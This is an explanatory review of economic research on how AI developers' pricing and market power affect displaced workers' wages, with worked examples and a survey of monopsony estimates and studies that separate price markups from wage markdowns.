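Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a developer with considerable market power serves society best by pricing closer to marginal cost. But in the very short run, before workers have had time to change jobs, a developer that cares about stable wages should charge more, especially for AI that replaces low-paid work, and lower the price as people leave for other jobs.

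Even the monopoly price protects workers' pay only modestly. As in the worked example, the wage equals the price of the AI. If the AI costs half the old wage and sells for 32 percent above cost, workers earn 66 percent of their old pay. They would earn 57.5 percent if the developer charged 15 percent above cost, and 50 percent if it sold at cost.

Distribution matters little in these results because low-paid workers do not all live in poor households. Cashiers are among the worst-paid workers in the country, but their households are on average at the 42nd percentile of income. Many of the poorest households have no earnings to lose. Even a developer ten times as progressive as the American tax system would add only about one percentage point to the price of AI that replaces low-paid work.

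But these weights stay fixed when AI arrives. A cashier who loses a third of her pay gets the same weight as before, although each dollar probably matters more to her now. Only the term for stable wages captures anything like this, and its weight is an assumption.

Lehr and Restrepo also argue against taxing AI that already sells at a monopoly price, because a price increase wastes more when the price is already further above cost. In the worked example, raising the price from cost, which is 50, to 51 moves 30.5 to workers and destroys 1, while raising it from 55 to 56 moves 35.5 to workers and destroys 11.

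The argument weakens when developers compete. With several identical developers, the rule divides the term 1 − μ by their number, which brings the price closer to cost. Making AI cheaper then brings little benefit, and protecting workers becomes the main reason to depart from the market price.

The paper discloses on its first page that Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. AI developers would earn less profit if they followed the paper's advice, but they would benefit from its argument against taxing AI.

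### When a high price hurts displaced workers again

In their exercise, Lehr and Restrepo assume that the developer's profits go to investors in the same economy and that workers who change occupation do not push down pay in their new one. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) change both assumptions in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*. They model a country that buys its AI from a foreign supplier, so the supplier's profits leave the country.

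The country has two sectors, one of which has firms that can use AI. Each of these firms adopts it fully or not at all. A firm that adopts AI still needs skilled workers but no unskilled ones. The unskilled workers all move to the other sector, where more of them work alongside a limited number of skilled workers. Each unskilled worker there adds less to output, so the unskilled wage falls.

If the supplier raises its price here, no workers are brought back as long as AI remains cheaper than the old method, whereas in the worked example each increase of 1 in the price of AI brought back one worker. The higher price also raises the cost of goods made with AI and sends more income out of the country, which then supports fewer firms and fewer varieties of goods. Athey and Scott Morton call the result "double harm" if displaced workers' real wages fall when cheap AI arrives and fall again when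 its price goes up.

The second loss is not certain. A higher AI price shrinks the sector that uses AI, and some of its skilled workers move to the other sector, where they make unskilled workers more productive. This raises unskilled workers' money wages a little. They lose only if their cost of living rises by more than their wages. For example, if goods made with AI make up half of their spending and rise in price by 4 percent, their wages must rise by 2 percent to keep up.

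Athey and Scott Morton find the second loss more likely when goods made with AI make up a substantial share of spending, and when skilled and unskilled workers in the other sector can easily do each other's jobs. When they can, the arrival of more skilled workers does little to raise unskilled pay. If the two kinds of worker must work in fixed proportions, a higher AI price can leave unskilled workers better off.

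But easy substitution also reduces the first loss. If skilled and unskilled workers were perfect substitutes, crowding into the other sector would not lower unskilled wages. When the only fee is a charge per unit of AI, double harm therefore requires the two kinds of worker to differ enough that crowding lowers unskilled wages, but not so much that a higher AI price brings much relief.

The paper gives no numerical estimate of the two losses in its main model. A new calculation with simple values suggests that the second can be much smaller than the first. Suppose the country has equal numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, who earn equal shares of the other sector's income. Households spend half their income on goods that can be made with AI, and each firm that makes them faces a demand elasticity of 4. Making one unit of these goods takes one skilled worker and either one unskilled worker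 or one unit of AI. Because the model has no exports, it does not specify how the country pays for its AI. The calculation assumes that the supplier spends its fees on the other sector's output.

If the AI is free, unskilled workers' real wages end up 28 percent below their level before AI. As the supplier raises its fee from zero, the loss shrinks to 25.0 percent, then grows to 25.4 percent at the highest fee firms will pay, which is also the fee that brings the supplier the most revenue. Double harm does occur here, but the second loss is less than half a percentage point, and its size would differ with other values in the model.

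### Why a cap on one fee raises the other

In Athey and Scott Morton's model, the AI supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee that each firm pays once, however much it uses.

In the usual theory of such pricing, the number of buyers is fixed. The seller then does best to charge a usage fee close to cost, so that buyers use the product as much as they should, and to collect its profit through the access fee. In this model, access fees also do damage, because firms must earn enough to cover them. The number of firms that can survive is

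N = E/(ε(F + φ)),

where E is what customers spend on the sector's goods, F is a firm's other fixed cost and φ is the access fee. If spending stays the same, an access fee as large as F halves the number of firms, and customers lose half the varieties.

The supplier can raise its fees only until firms would rather go back to employing people. This sets a ceiling on the usage fee:

usage fee ≤ k × (F/(F + φ))^(1/(ε − 1)) − s,

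where k is the cost of making a unit without AI and s is the cost of the skilled labor needed with it. Suppose k is 100, s is 50 and ε is 4. Without an access fee, the supplier can charge up to 50 for each unit. If a regulator caps the usage fee at 30, the supplier can add an access fee equal to about 95 percent of a firm's other fixed costs before any firm has reason to stop using AI. (This holds wages constant.) The cap lowers the cost of each unit but nearly halves the number of firms that a given amount of spending can support. Athey and Scott Morton therefore recommend regulating both fees.

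The ceiling also depends on displaced workers' pay, because k includes the wages of the people a firm would otherwise employ. When other firms adopt AI, those wages fall, so going back to human labor becomes more attractive and the supplier has to charge less. If a government helps displaced workers into better-paid jobs, human labor becomes more expensive and the supplier can raise its fees. Athey and Scott Morton favor such help, for example through hiring in health care and education, but in their model part of the benefit could go to the supplier unless the government also limits what the supplier charges.

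### Why workers can do better under competition after redistribution

In Jackson and Kanik's model, described in the previous section, replaceable workers earn more under an AI monopoly than under competition, and engineers earn less. Jackson and Kanik are mainly interested in what happens once the government redistributes.

The figures below are new calculations from the model's equations, using the paper's illustrative parameters. There are as many engineers as replaceable workers. Only engineers build AI, and each can build four units that each do one replaceable worker's job. Total output before AI is set to 100.

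| | Before AI | Competing AI producers | One AI producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable workers' total pay | 50 | 25 | 34.7 |
| Engineers' total pay | 50 | 100 | 72.1 |
| AI producers' profit | 0 | 0 | 11.8 |
| Total output | 100 | 125 | 118.6 |
| Engineers' pay after a tax that restores replaceable workers to 50 | 50 | 75 | 56.8 |

Without redistribution, replaceable workers prefer the monopoly. But if the government taxes engineers to bring replaceable workers back to 50, engineers keep 75 under competition and 56.8 under monopoly. Sharing the difference could make both groups better off.

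A tax on the monopolist's profit cannot by itself cover replaceable workers' losses at this stage, because they have lost 15.3 and the whole profit is only 11.8. In the paper's simulations, AI starts to replace people when an engineer can build just over one unit, but profit covers the loss only once an engineer can build about 5.9. Profit is small at first because the producer's sales and margin both start from zero, while wages begin to fall as soon as AI comes into use.

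A 50% tax on the profit would raise engineers' after-tax pay from 56.8 to 62.7. Capping the price of AI at the competitive level would raise it to 75. Taxing away all the profit would do the same, but only if the producer chose to produce as much as competing firms would, even though it would earn nothing at any level of output. Another assumption is that people work the same hours however heavily the government taxes them. If engineers responded by working less or moving abroad, the government would have less to redistribute.

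### Which assumptions lead to which answer

| Model | Where the developer's profit goes | What displaced workers do | Prices of goods | How the developer charges | Effect of dearer AI on displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example with competing buyers | To the developer, and counts as a gain | Return to their outside options | Fall as far as the price of AI allows | Per unit | Higher wages, and firms hire some back |
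| Lehr and Restrepo | To investors in the same economy | Move gradually, without lowering pay elsewhere | Fall as far as the price of AI allows | Per unit | Higher wages while they remain in the occupation |
| Athey and Scott Morton, when skilled and unskilled workers are close substitutes | Abroad | Crowd into the other sector | Fall less, or not at all, when fees are high | Per unit and for access | Lower real wages |
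| Athey and Scott Morton, when the two must work in fixed proportions | Abroad | Crowd into the other sector | Fall less, or not at all, when fees are high | Per unit and for access | Real wages can rise |
| Jackson and Kanik | To a domestic producer that the government can tax | Find other work, at a wage equal to the price of AI | Not separate from wages, since there is one final good | Per unit | Higher pay before taxes, but less output to share |

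The models differ most in whether firms rehire people when AI becomes more expensive. A high AI price directly protects workers' pay if firms would rehire, but if firms have reorganized too completely to do so, workers face higher prices and get little in return. Rehiring seems more likely early on, while firms still use AI alongside staff, as an insurer might with its call handlers. None of these papers estimates how wages have responded to an actual change in the price of AI.

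### How AI changes competition among the firms that buy it

Competition among the firms that use AI also affects how much of the saving from it reaches customers. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a draft working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models this competition and assumes that there are many competing AI producers, so no single developer dominates.

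Adopting AI has a fixed cost in their model, so large firms adopt first. When AI then gets cheaper, large firms that already use it cut their costs and gain customers, which raises concentration. But some smaller firms also begin to find AI worth the fixed cost, and they win customers back. On balance, concentration rises until about 15 percent of firms use AI and falls after that. American adoption was already about 18 percent at the start of 2026, so the model predicts that further adoption will reduce concentration.

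Lower concentration does not always lead to lower markups. If adoption spreads because AI gets cheaper, the average markup keeps rising, since firms that use AI keep part of their savings. If adoption spreads because the fixed cost falls, the average markup rises at first and then declines as smaller firms, which have lower markups, gain customers.

Firooz and colleagues looked for this pattern in 88 American industries. They measured AI use by the share of job advertisements that require AI skills, and compared it with sales and markups. Between 2010 and 2018, industries where this share grew faster became more concentrated. When an industry's AI growth was one standard deviation higher, its largest firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more. The link between AI growth and concentration almost disappeared between 2019 and 2025. In both periods, markups rose faster in industries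 with faster AI growth.

This fits the model but does not show that AI caused either change. The sales figures cover only firms in a database of listed companies, and advertisements for AI skills may miss firms that buy a finished product. The turning point of 15 percent comes from the model, not the industry data, and survey estimates of the adoption rate range from 18 percent to more than 70 percent.

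A developer that charges an access fee adds to the fixed cost of adopting AI, which deters small firms more than large ones. The model implies that such a fee would make the industries that use AI more concentrated once adoption has passed the turning point.

None of the four papers gives the firms that buy AI any power over wages. The worked example can include this power if the developer sells to the single firm with power over both its price and its wages. The developer again charges 55. The firm employs 17.5 people at a wage of 37.5 and sells 22.5 units at 77.5 each. If it owned the AI and paid only the running cost of 50, the wage would be 35 and the price 75. The developer's markup raises the wage by 2.5, half as much as when the buyers compete. The buyer's own power has a much larger effect, lowering the wage by 17.5 from the 55 that competing buyers would pay.

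## Experiments and natural experiments on employers' power over pay

In the worked example, the firm replaces workers who earn 40 with AI that costs 50. This is profitable because η is only 2 at that wage. If η were above 4, the marginal cost of labor would be less than 50 and the firm would keep those workers.

The supply curve in the example is an assumption. Economists have estimated η for real employers in more than 70 studies, and their estimates range from about 0.1 to more than 10.

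### Ways to measure η

Comparing firms that pay different wages is a poor way to measure η, because the firms also differ in other ways. For example, a pleasant workplace may attract plenty of people at low pay, which hides the effect of pay.

The cleanest solution is to offer people randomly chosen wages and see how many accept. Mexico's federal government did this in a recruitment drive for its Regional Development Program. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) measured how pay changed the pool of applicants and the share of selected candidates who took the job, and found an η of 2.15. Caldwell and colleagues call this arguably the cleanest such estimate, but it comes from one public employer.

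Dube, Jacobs, Naidu and Suri (2020) ran an experiment on work closer to the data labeling that AI companies buy. They posted 5,500 image-tagging tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Workers who finished a first task could choose to tag more images at a randomly assigned rate between 5 and 15 cents an image. The rate had little effect on how many accepted. η was only about 0.1, which means that tripling the rate would raise that number by about 12 percent.

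Taken literally, an η of 0.1 would let a buyer pay 9 percent of what the work adds to its revenue. That is hard to believe of a whole labor market, but the experiment measured only whether workers who had already found and started the task would do a little more of it. Over months, low pay might drive many of them to other buyers or off the site.

Surveys can ask about longer periods. Researchers offer workers a choice between hypothetical jobs and vary the pay and conditions at random. Dube, Naidu and Reich (2022) studied low-wage workers this way and found that differences between jobs, including how much dignity people have at work, do much to limit movement between employers. A weakness of this method is that workers don't have to live with their choices. Mas and Pallais (2017) checked whether this affected answers about alternative work arrangements, and their survey results were consistent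 with their field experiment.

Natural experiments use pay changes that happen for outside reasons. The Nurse Pay Act of 1990 made American veterans' hospitals raise nurses' pay by different amounts in different areas. Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs (2010) found that the raises attracted few additional nurses, and their estimate of η was also 0.1. But the estimate assumes that the hospitals hired every suitable nurse who wanted a job. A hospital with a fixed budget might have hired fewer nurses after the raises. Nearby hospitals also raised their pay in response, so the veterans' hospitals gained less of a pay advantage than their own raises suggest.

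Emanuel and Harrington (2025) found a very different result at a warehouse company that introduced its own $15 minimum wage, which raised pay more at some sites than at others. Departures fell by 8.7 percent for each one percent increase in pay. They observed only departures, so calculating η requires an assumption about hiring. Researchers usually assume that higher pay attracts recruits as strongly as it retains staff, which doubles the figure to about 17.

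Other natural experiments change how many workers a firm wants. Kroft and colleagues studied construction firms that won government contracts at auction. A winner needs more workers and may have to raise wages to get them, so dividing the percentage growth in its workforce by the percentage growth in its wages gives η, which was about 4. However, a firm that needs workers quickly may also advertise more or improve conditions. Kroft and colleagues found no changes in safety or non-wage compensation.

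Structural methods rely on a model of the firm or of workers' choices. Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022) used data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2014 to estimate the marginal revenue product, which is the revenue an extra worker adds, and compared it with the wage. Wages averaged 65 percent of the marginal revenue product, which corresponds to an η of 1.9 only if firms use all the power that η gives them. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how firms produce and what they can charge, and small changes in these assumptions can change it considerably.

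Caldwell and colleagues group the studies by design:

| Design | Studies | Mean η | Median η | Wage implied by the median, as a share of the marginal revenue product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments, including surveys | 7 | 1.96 | 2.13 | 68% |
| Natural experiments that change pay | 16 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 59% |
| Natural experiments that change a firm's demand for labor | 9 | 4.14 | 3.87 | 79% |
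| Estimates from firms' production | 6 | 3.02 | 2.23 | 69% |
| Models with parameters chosen to fit data | 5 | 2.19 | 1.73 | 63% |
| Comparisons without an experiment | 26 | 1.67 | 1.48 | 60% |

(These rows cover 69 of the review's 73 studies. The last column applies η/(1 + η) to the median.)

Across all 73 studies, the median is 1.9 and the mean is 3.0.

### Why workers stay when pay is low

A person works for a particular firm only if they know about the job, prefer it to the other jobs they know about, and prefer it to not working. Caldwell and colleagues multiply the probabilities of these events. The percentage change in a product is approximately the sum of the percentage changes in its factors, so η is a sum too:

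η = effect of pay on whether workers consider the firm + effect on their choice between it and other employers + effect on their choice between it and not working.

The middle term is a sum, with one part for every other employer that a worker might choose. The sum has few parts if there are few employers, or if searching for work is hard and workers know about few employers. Each part is small if workers have strong and differing tastes for jobs.

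In two studies, η was higher when workers had more alternatives. Caldwell and Oehlsen (2023) worked with Uber to offer drivers 10 to 50 percent more per trip for a week. Drivers who could also work for its rival Lyft responded much more strongly than those who could not. Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2016) studied a reform in the United Arab Emirates that made it easier for migrant workers to change employers when their contracts expired. The reform raised η from 1 to 2.5, which raises the wage implied by the formula from 50 to 71 percent of the marginal revenue product.

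### Is η closer to 2 or to 7?

Sokolova and Sorensen (2020), in *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, collected 1,320 estimates from 53 studies and put η at 7.1. At that value, the wage would be 88 percent of the marginal revenue product, compared with 67 percent at an η of 2. With an η of 7.1, the firm in the worked example would not replace a worker earning 40 with AI that costs 50.

The 7.1 includes a correction for publication bias, the tendency of researchers to report some results and leave out others. A negative η would mean that higher pay drives workers away, so researchers who find one are likely to distrust their model and try another. Sokolova and Sorensen estimate that clearly positive results are more than 20 times as likely to be reported as negative ones. The missing negative results make the average of the reported ones too high, so the correction lowers η.

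They apply two corrections to the studies that directly measure how employment, hiring or departures respond to pay. One gives an η between 0.55 and 4.0, depending on how they weight the estimates, and the other gives 0.16.

The 7.1 comes from a later step that relates the estimates to 23 features of the studies and predicts what a study with the best features would find. The prediction removes publication bias, but it also assumes a large sample, recent data, many citations and publication in a top journal. The top-journal assumption accounts for half of the 7.1. Top journals may well publish better research, which would make this assumption reasonable. But the difference between journals shrinks by more than half when every study counts equally, and it reverses among estimates that use an experiment or something similar.

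*Labor Market Monopsony* (Kline 2025), a review of the theory and its puzzles, uses a third figure, 4.5, which is the average from top journals.

| How the evidence is summarized | η | Implied wage, as a share of the marginal revenue product |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 73 studies (Caldwell and colleagues) | 1.9 | 66% |
| Mean of the same studies | 3.0 | 75% |
| Mean of estimates in top journals (Kline) | 4.5 | 82% |
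| Median of estimates in top journals | 1.9 | 66% |
| Prediction for a study with the best features (Sokolova and Sorensen) | 7.1 | 88% |
| The same prediction without the top journal | 3.6 | 78% |
| Direct estimates after the first correction for publication bias | 0.55 to 4.0 | 35% to 80% |
| Direct estimates after the second correction | 0.16 | 14% |

(Both top-journal rows give each study equal weight. The prediction without the top journal is a new calculation from the paper's coefficients.)

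The estimates of 2 and 7 therefore conflict less than they appear to. The 95 percent confidence interval around 7.1 runs from 1.75 to 12.5, so it includes the median of 1.9. A few large estimates also raise the means well above the typical result. Together, the studies make a value below 4 more likely, at least over short periods, but they do not rule out 7.

### Why the methods disagree

Workers need time to find other jobs, and most experiments are short. Bassier and Manning (2025) found an η of 1 to 2 in the short run and 4 to 6 in the long run. An insurer deciding whether to build a call-answering system has to think years ahead, so the long-run figure matters more. With an η of 5, the marginal cost of labor at a wage of 40 is 48, so AI that costs 50 would not be worth using. With the short-run η of 2, the marginal cost would be 60, and the same AI would be worth using.

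Natural experiments that change a firm's demand for labor can overstate η. If a firm raises wages by 2 percent, advertises heavily and grows by 8 percent, attributing all of the growth to pay gives an η of 4. If pay brought in only half of the new workers, the true η is 2. These experiments can also understate η, because a successful firm may share its gains with its staff by raising pay more than it needs to.

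Reversing the calculation produces much larger disagreements. Most of the studies that Sokolova and Sorensen collected estimate how the number of workers responds to the wage, and their median η is 1.4. Others estimate how the wage changes with the number of workers, and their median result converts to an η of about 14. Workplaces that are popular for reasons other than pay can explain part of the gap. They grow without raising wages, so it looks as if employers can hire as many people as they like at the going rate.

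The gap narrows but does not disappear when studies use an experiment or something close to one. The two methods may measure different kinds of power. A hiring firm competes for people who are already looking for a job, whereas its existing staff have built up skills that are worth less elsewhere. Sokolova and Sorensen also suggest that estimates based on actual wages may be higher because firms do not use all the power they have.

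### Why a low η need not mean an equally low wage

Acemoglu, He and Le Maire (2025) found evidence of such unused power in the United States and Denmark. When companies appointed managers with business degrees, wages fell, more workers quit and profits rose, while productivity stayed the same. The workers' alternatives had presumably not changed. Caldwell and colleagues take this as a sign that the firms could already have paid less, but workplace norms had kept the earlier managers from doing so.

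Pay can also affect how hard people work. A rearranged version of Kline's formula shows how this raises the wage:

w = (η × MRPL + E)/(1 + η).

E is 100 times the extra revenue per worker that the firm gains from better effort when it raises pay by one percent. If η is 2 and the marginal revenue product is 60, a firm that gets no extra effort from higher pay will pay 40. If a one percent raise brings in an extra 0.18 per worker through better effort, E is 18 and the firm pays 46. Emanuel and Harrington found that better pay raised productivity at the warehouse company, but according to Kline, researchers have documented large effects of this kind only in certain specialized settings.

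Dube, Giuliano and Leonard (2019) studied raises at a large American retailer and found that workers' decisions to quit depended only weakly on what other employers paid, which implies a low η. Those decisions depended strongly on what close coworkers earned, so a firm may be unable to use its power over pay selectively, since workers paid less than their coworkers could find it unfair and quit.

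Many employers also set pay by simple rules, such as round numbers or one rate for the whole country. When η is low, this costs them little. In the variant of the worked example where the firm sells at a fixed price of 60, the best wage is 40 and yields a profit of 400. A firm that pays 42 still earns 396, so a wage 5 percent too high costs it 1 percent of its profit. In a competitive market, the same mistake could eliminate the firm's profit.

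Union agreements, like the minimum wages and individual bargaining described earlier, can also separate pay from η.

Profits give another reason to doubt that firms keep the whole markdown. In the simplest model, where labor is the only cost and every worker adds the same revenue, the profit margin equals the markdown. An η of 2 would then mean a margin of 33 percent, and Kline's figure of 4.5 would mean 18 percent. Actual profits in the American economy are about 8 percent after the cost of capital, by one estimate that Kline cites. Firms spend some of the difference on recruitment and other inputs. But Kline finds it hard to get the margin below 30 percent in a model that also matches the small share of productivity gains that firms pass on to workers.

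Caldwell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the labor share. An η of 3 would put workers' share of income between 47 and 60 percent, and the lower end is well below the share workers actually receive. If the low estimates of η are right, many employers probably pay more than the simple formula predicts.

### How AI could change employers' power

AI could leave workers with fewer jobs worth moving to. Suppose an insurer has a quarter of the call-handling jobs in its area and an η of 2, as in the earlier example. If rival insurers automate and the first insurer's share of the remaining jobs rises to half, η falls to 1, and the wage falls from 67 to 50 percent of the marginal revenue product. Call handlers who could easily move into other occupations would lose less.

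The evidence for this mechanism comes from settings that don't involve AI. Prager and Schmitt (2021) found that hospital mergers slowed wage growth when they greatly increased concentration, and several studies have found that in recessions, pay has less effect on workers' decisions to leave. Automation also has an effect in the other direction, because a firm that needs fewer people can stop paying the wage that attracted the most reluctant ones. In the worked example, cutting the workforce from 20 to 15 raises η from 2 to 2.33.

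Cheaper job search should weaken employers. In a simple search model that Caldwell and colleagues describe, workers hear of λ offers on average and take the best one. The number who accept a wage w is proportional to

e^(−λ(1 − F(w))),

where F(w) is the share of offers that pay less than w. This makes η proportional to λ. If an AI assistant doubled the number of offers that each worker heard of, and the offers themselves stayed the same, η would double. A rise from 2 to 4 would lift the wage from 67 to 80 percent of the marginal revenue product.

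Experience so far gives little reason to expect so much. Economists once predicted that the internet would eliminate the costs of job search, but Caldwell and colleagues note that these costs have persisted. The Mechanical Turk experiment found a very low η even though workers on the site can reach other tasks in a few clicks. Search tools also don't remove differences in workers' tastes, which Caldwell and colleagues consider the main source of employers' power.

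AI might also help firms tailor pay to each worker. In Kline's account, employers face a rising labor supply curve because workers have different alternatives that firms cannot observe. Software that predicts who is likely to quit would give firms some of this information, so they could pay less to the workers least likely to leave.

Sharma (2023) estimated an η of 1.2 for women and 2.7 for men in Brazil's textile industry. If firms there set separate wages for women and men by the simple formula, women would earn 55 percent of their marginal revenue product and men 73 percent. In practice, Sharma found that firms provided too little of the working conditions that women value, so comparing wages alone would have missed the difference in treatment.

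Evidence that Caldwell and colleagues cite suggests that, even without AI, most German firms are willing to pay different wages to workers they consider equally productive. Workers compare their pay with their coworkers', which limits the practice, but software that sets pay privately could weaken this limit. Breza and colleagues (2019) found that workers in village labor markets would accept lower wages in private than when others could see.

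Closer monitoring could also lower pay. In Caldwell and colleagues' model of effort, a worker who slacks off risks losing the job, but that risk deters slacking only if the job pays more than the worker's outside option. The necessary premium is c/P, where c is the effort's cost to the worker in money terms and P is the chance that the firm notices slacking. If c is 5 and software raises P from one half to 1, the premium falls from 10 to 5.

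These effects of tailored pay and closer monitoring are inferences from theory and from studies of ordinary employers. The May 2026 review gives no estimate of how algorithms affect pay and lists this as a question for future research. According to the review, the same technology could also help rival firms find and poach workers, which would raise η.

Tailored pay could save some jobs, because the firm in the worked example would not use the AI if it could pay each worker no more than their outside option.

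## Studies that measure power over prices and power over wages together

An estimate of η explains only part of the gap between what workers produce and what they earn. The rest comes from the firm's power over its prices. A few studies have measured power over prices and power over wages in the same firms, but their results differ on which one costs workers more. One reason is that, in its accounts, a firm that replaces workers with machines can look like a firm with growing market power.

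### What goes wrong when a study measures only one

Suppose customers pay 100 for what a worker makes. The firm faces a demand elasticity of 7.3, so the worker adds only 86 to its revenue. It also faces an η of 4.1, so it pays the worker 69. A researcher who knows η but assumes that the firm has no power over its price will conclude that the worker gets 80, which understates the loss. A researcher who attributes the whole gap of 31 to power over wages will conclude that η is only a little above 2, which overstates that power because part of the gap comes from the firm's power over its price.

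*Price Markups or Wage Markdowns?* (Ren and Zhang, 2025) points out that a similar mistake can occur with prices. When a firm's costs go up, it often raises its price by less than the full increase, and economists have tended to conclude that it accepted a smaller markup. But a firm that raises its price sells less and needs fewer workers, and if it has monopsony power, it can pay the remaining workers less. Its costs therefore rise by less than they first seemed to, and its markup may not have changed.

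### Comparing labor with an input that has a fixed price

The production-function method separates the two kinds of power by using an input whose price the firm can't influence. A carmaker that can buy any amount of steel at the going price keeps buying until another dollar's worth adds exactly a dollar to revenue. It stops hiring before that point, because hiring more people raises everyone's pay.

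The method requires the output elasticity of each input, which is the percentage by which output grows when the firm uses one percent more of that input. Then

output elasticity of materials / materials' share of revenue = markup

output elasticity of labor / payroll's share of revenue = markup × (MRPL / wage).

Dividing the labor ratio by the materials ratio gives the marginal revenue product of labor (MRPL) divided by the wage. Suppose a firm with revenue of 100 spends 50 on materials and 20 on payroll, and its output elasticities are 0.6 for materials and 0.3 for labor. The materials ratio is 0.6/0.5, so the markup is 1.2. The labor ratio is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the wage is 20 percent below the MRPL.

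The revenue shares come from company accounts, but researchers have to estimate the elasticities. This is difficult because productive firms make more and also buy more inputs, so simply comparing firms would attribute some of the output from good management to the inputs. Most accounts also record sales in money rather than units, so a price increase looks like extra production.

Many studies also assume that technical progress makes all inputs more productive in the same proportion. Automation violates this assumption by lowering the output elasticity of labor, and a researcher who misses this decline will mistake it for growing monopsony power.

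The method also fails if the firm has power over its suppliers. If the firm in the example pays 10 percent less for materials than they add to its revenue, its true markup is only 1.08 and its true markdown is 28 percent, so the method overstates power over prices and understates power over wages.

Finally, a firm may have labor costs that don't appear in the payroll. In *Do Temporary Workers Face Higher Wage Markdowns?*, a study of Indian car plants, Luparello (2025) notes that researchers cannot distinguish a markdown from the cost of coordinating different kinds of workers using production data alone. Luparello therefore estimates separately how workers choose between plants.

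### Builders that won and lost government auctions

Kroft and colleagues, whose estimate of η appears in the previous section, also measured construction firms' power over prices. They linked 2001–2015 tax returns to auctions in which 28 state transportation departments awarded road and bridge work, almost always to the lowest bidder. The linked data cover about 7,900 firms and 360,000 workers, and include both winning and losing bids.

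Winners' employment grew by 8.3 percent relative to losers', and their pay per worker by 2.0 percent, which gives an η of 4.1. But a firm might bid low because it expects to find workers easily, so winners might have grown more even without the contract. Kroft and colleagues therefore also compared winners with losers that had bid nearly the same amount, since these firms should be alike in other ways. This comparison gives an η of 3.5.

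The wage increase is small and hard to measure precisely. For workers who stayed with the same firm, it was 2.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.1 to 3.5 percent. Even if employment growth were known exactly, η could be anywhere from 2.4 to about 7. A different method applied to the whole construction industry gave 4.0, which makes the middle of that range more believable.

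Kroft and colleagues estimated the markup by comparing firms' revenue with their costs, including the raises that existing workers get when a firm hires. They used firms' bids to account for differences in productivity, since more productive firms can afford to bid lower. They estimated a demand elasticity of 7.3 and a markup of 1.16.

In the version published in 2025, Kroft and colleagues put the wage about 20 percent below the marginal revenue product and the price 16 percent above marginal cost. They also report a total markdown and a total markup, each of which combines power over wages with power over prices. The total markdown is about 31 percent, measured against the value of the worker's output (leaving aside the cost of materials). The total markup is about 45 percent, measured against a cost that counts only the wages paid and not the raises that hiring requires.

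### Who gets the rents in construction

Workers in these firms earn about $59,100 a year. Kroft and colleagues estimate that $11,600 of this is rent, meaning that the average worker would take a pay cut of that size before moving to the next-best job. Firms make profits of $43,100 per worker after paying for materials and equipment, so workers get about a fifth of the combined rent and profit. Some of the profit may repay earlier spending, for example on a convenient location or a license to bid, and that part would not strictly be rent.

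Workers get a larger share of the additional rents from a government contract, about 40 percent, because the firm has to raise everyone's pay to hire enough people. This estimate depends heavily on the model. In the simulation, a contract increases the winning firm's workforce from 12.8 to 24.7 people, whereas average growth in the tax records is only 8.3 percent.

Kroft and colleagues also simulated what would happen if η fell by half while the firm could still employ its existing workforce at the existing wage.

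| Effect of halving η | Employment | Wage | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with no power over its price | −27% | −16% | +10% |
| Firm with the estimated power over its price | −15% | −9% | +1% |

The second firm cuts fewer jobs because its price rises when its output falls. Likewise, a firm that gains power over its price cuts output by less if it also has monopsony power, because its wages fall as it shrinks, making production cheaper.

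### How high prices lower pay at other firms

The simulations for construction change one firm at a time. *What Drives Wage Stagnation* (Deb, Eeckhout and colleagues, 2022) studies the American economy more broadly, using Census Bureau data on individual workplaces from 1997 to 2016. The sample covers manufacturing, farming, mining and company headquarters.

When one firm raises its price, it sells less and hires fewer people. If the firm is small relative to the economy, workers elsewhere are barely affected. But when firms in many industries raise their prices, total demand for labor falls, and so does pay, even at firms with little market power of their own. Deb and colleagues assume that people supply only about 0.25 percent less labor when pay falls by one percent, so in their model the drop in demand reduces pay much more than employment.

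They estimate that the average markup rose from 1.69 to 2.2. The average ratio of the marginal revenue product to the wage rose only from 1.37 to 1.4, which means the markdown rose from 27 to 29 percent. In 2016, monopoly power accounted for 75 percent of the reduction in wages and monopsony power for 25 percent.

In a simple calculation with identical firms, workers receive 1/(markup × MRPL/wage) of what they produce, which is 43 percent with the 1997 averages and 32 percent with the 2016 averages. Most of the drop comes from the markup, since the share would have fallen to 33 percent if only the markup had changed. Productivity would have had to grow by a third to keep wages from falling.

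The division into 75 and 25 percent is only approximate. In a draft from May 2022, Deb and colleagues attributed 77 percent of the 2016 wage loss to monopoly power and 49 percent to monopsony power. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because each kind of power lowers wages more when the other has not already lowered them. The estimated markup for 2016 also rose, from 1.93 in the draft to 2.2 in the later version.

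Researchers cannot observe which firms compete with each other across a whole economy, so Deb and colleagues randomly grouped workplaces in the same industry into markets of 32. They then asked how many separate owners each market would need to match the observed ratio of revenue to payroll. Fewer owners means less competition, so firms charge more and pay workers less, which raises the ratio.

The answer depends on how easily customers switch between markets, for which Deb and colleagues used an elasticity of 1.2 from earlier research. With that value, a firm alone in its market would charge six times its marginal cost, and going from four equal firms to two would raise the markup from 1.5 to 2.0. Labor is also the only input in their model, so if firms replaced staff with software and their payroll fell relative to revenue, the method would show a decline in competition.

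### The opposite result for listed companies

Ren and Zhang used the production-function method on listed American companies from 1977 to 2019 and found that markups stayed stable while the wage markdown nearly doubled. They removed payroll from the inputs that firms are assumed to buy at a given price. Earlier studies had included it, so a falling payroll share made markups seem to rise.

Payroll's share of revenue fell by as much as 60 percent, while the output elasticity of labor fell by about 23 percent at most, a decline that Ren and Zhang consider consistent with automation. If both declines are at their largest, MRPL/wage rises by a factor of 0.77/0.40, or 1.9. If the elasticity had fallen by 40 percent, the factor would be only 1.5, and if it had fallen by 60 percent, monopsony power would not have grown. Ren and Zhang argue that the payroll share fell enough for their conclusion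 to hold despite errors in the estimated elasticity. But their payroll data cover only employees in the United States, so moving work abroad might also explain part of the fall in the payroll share.

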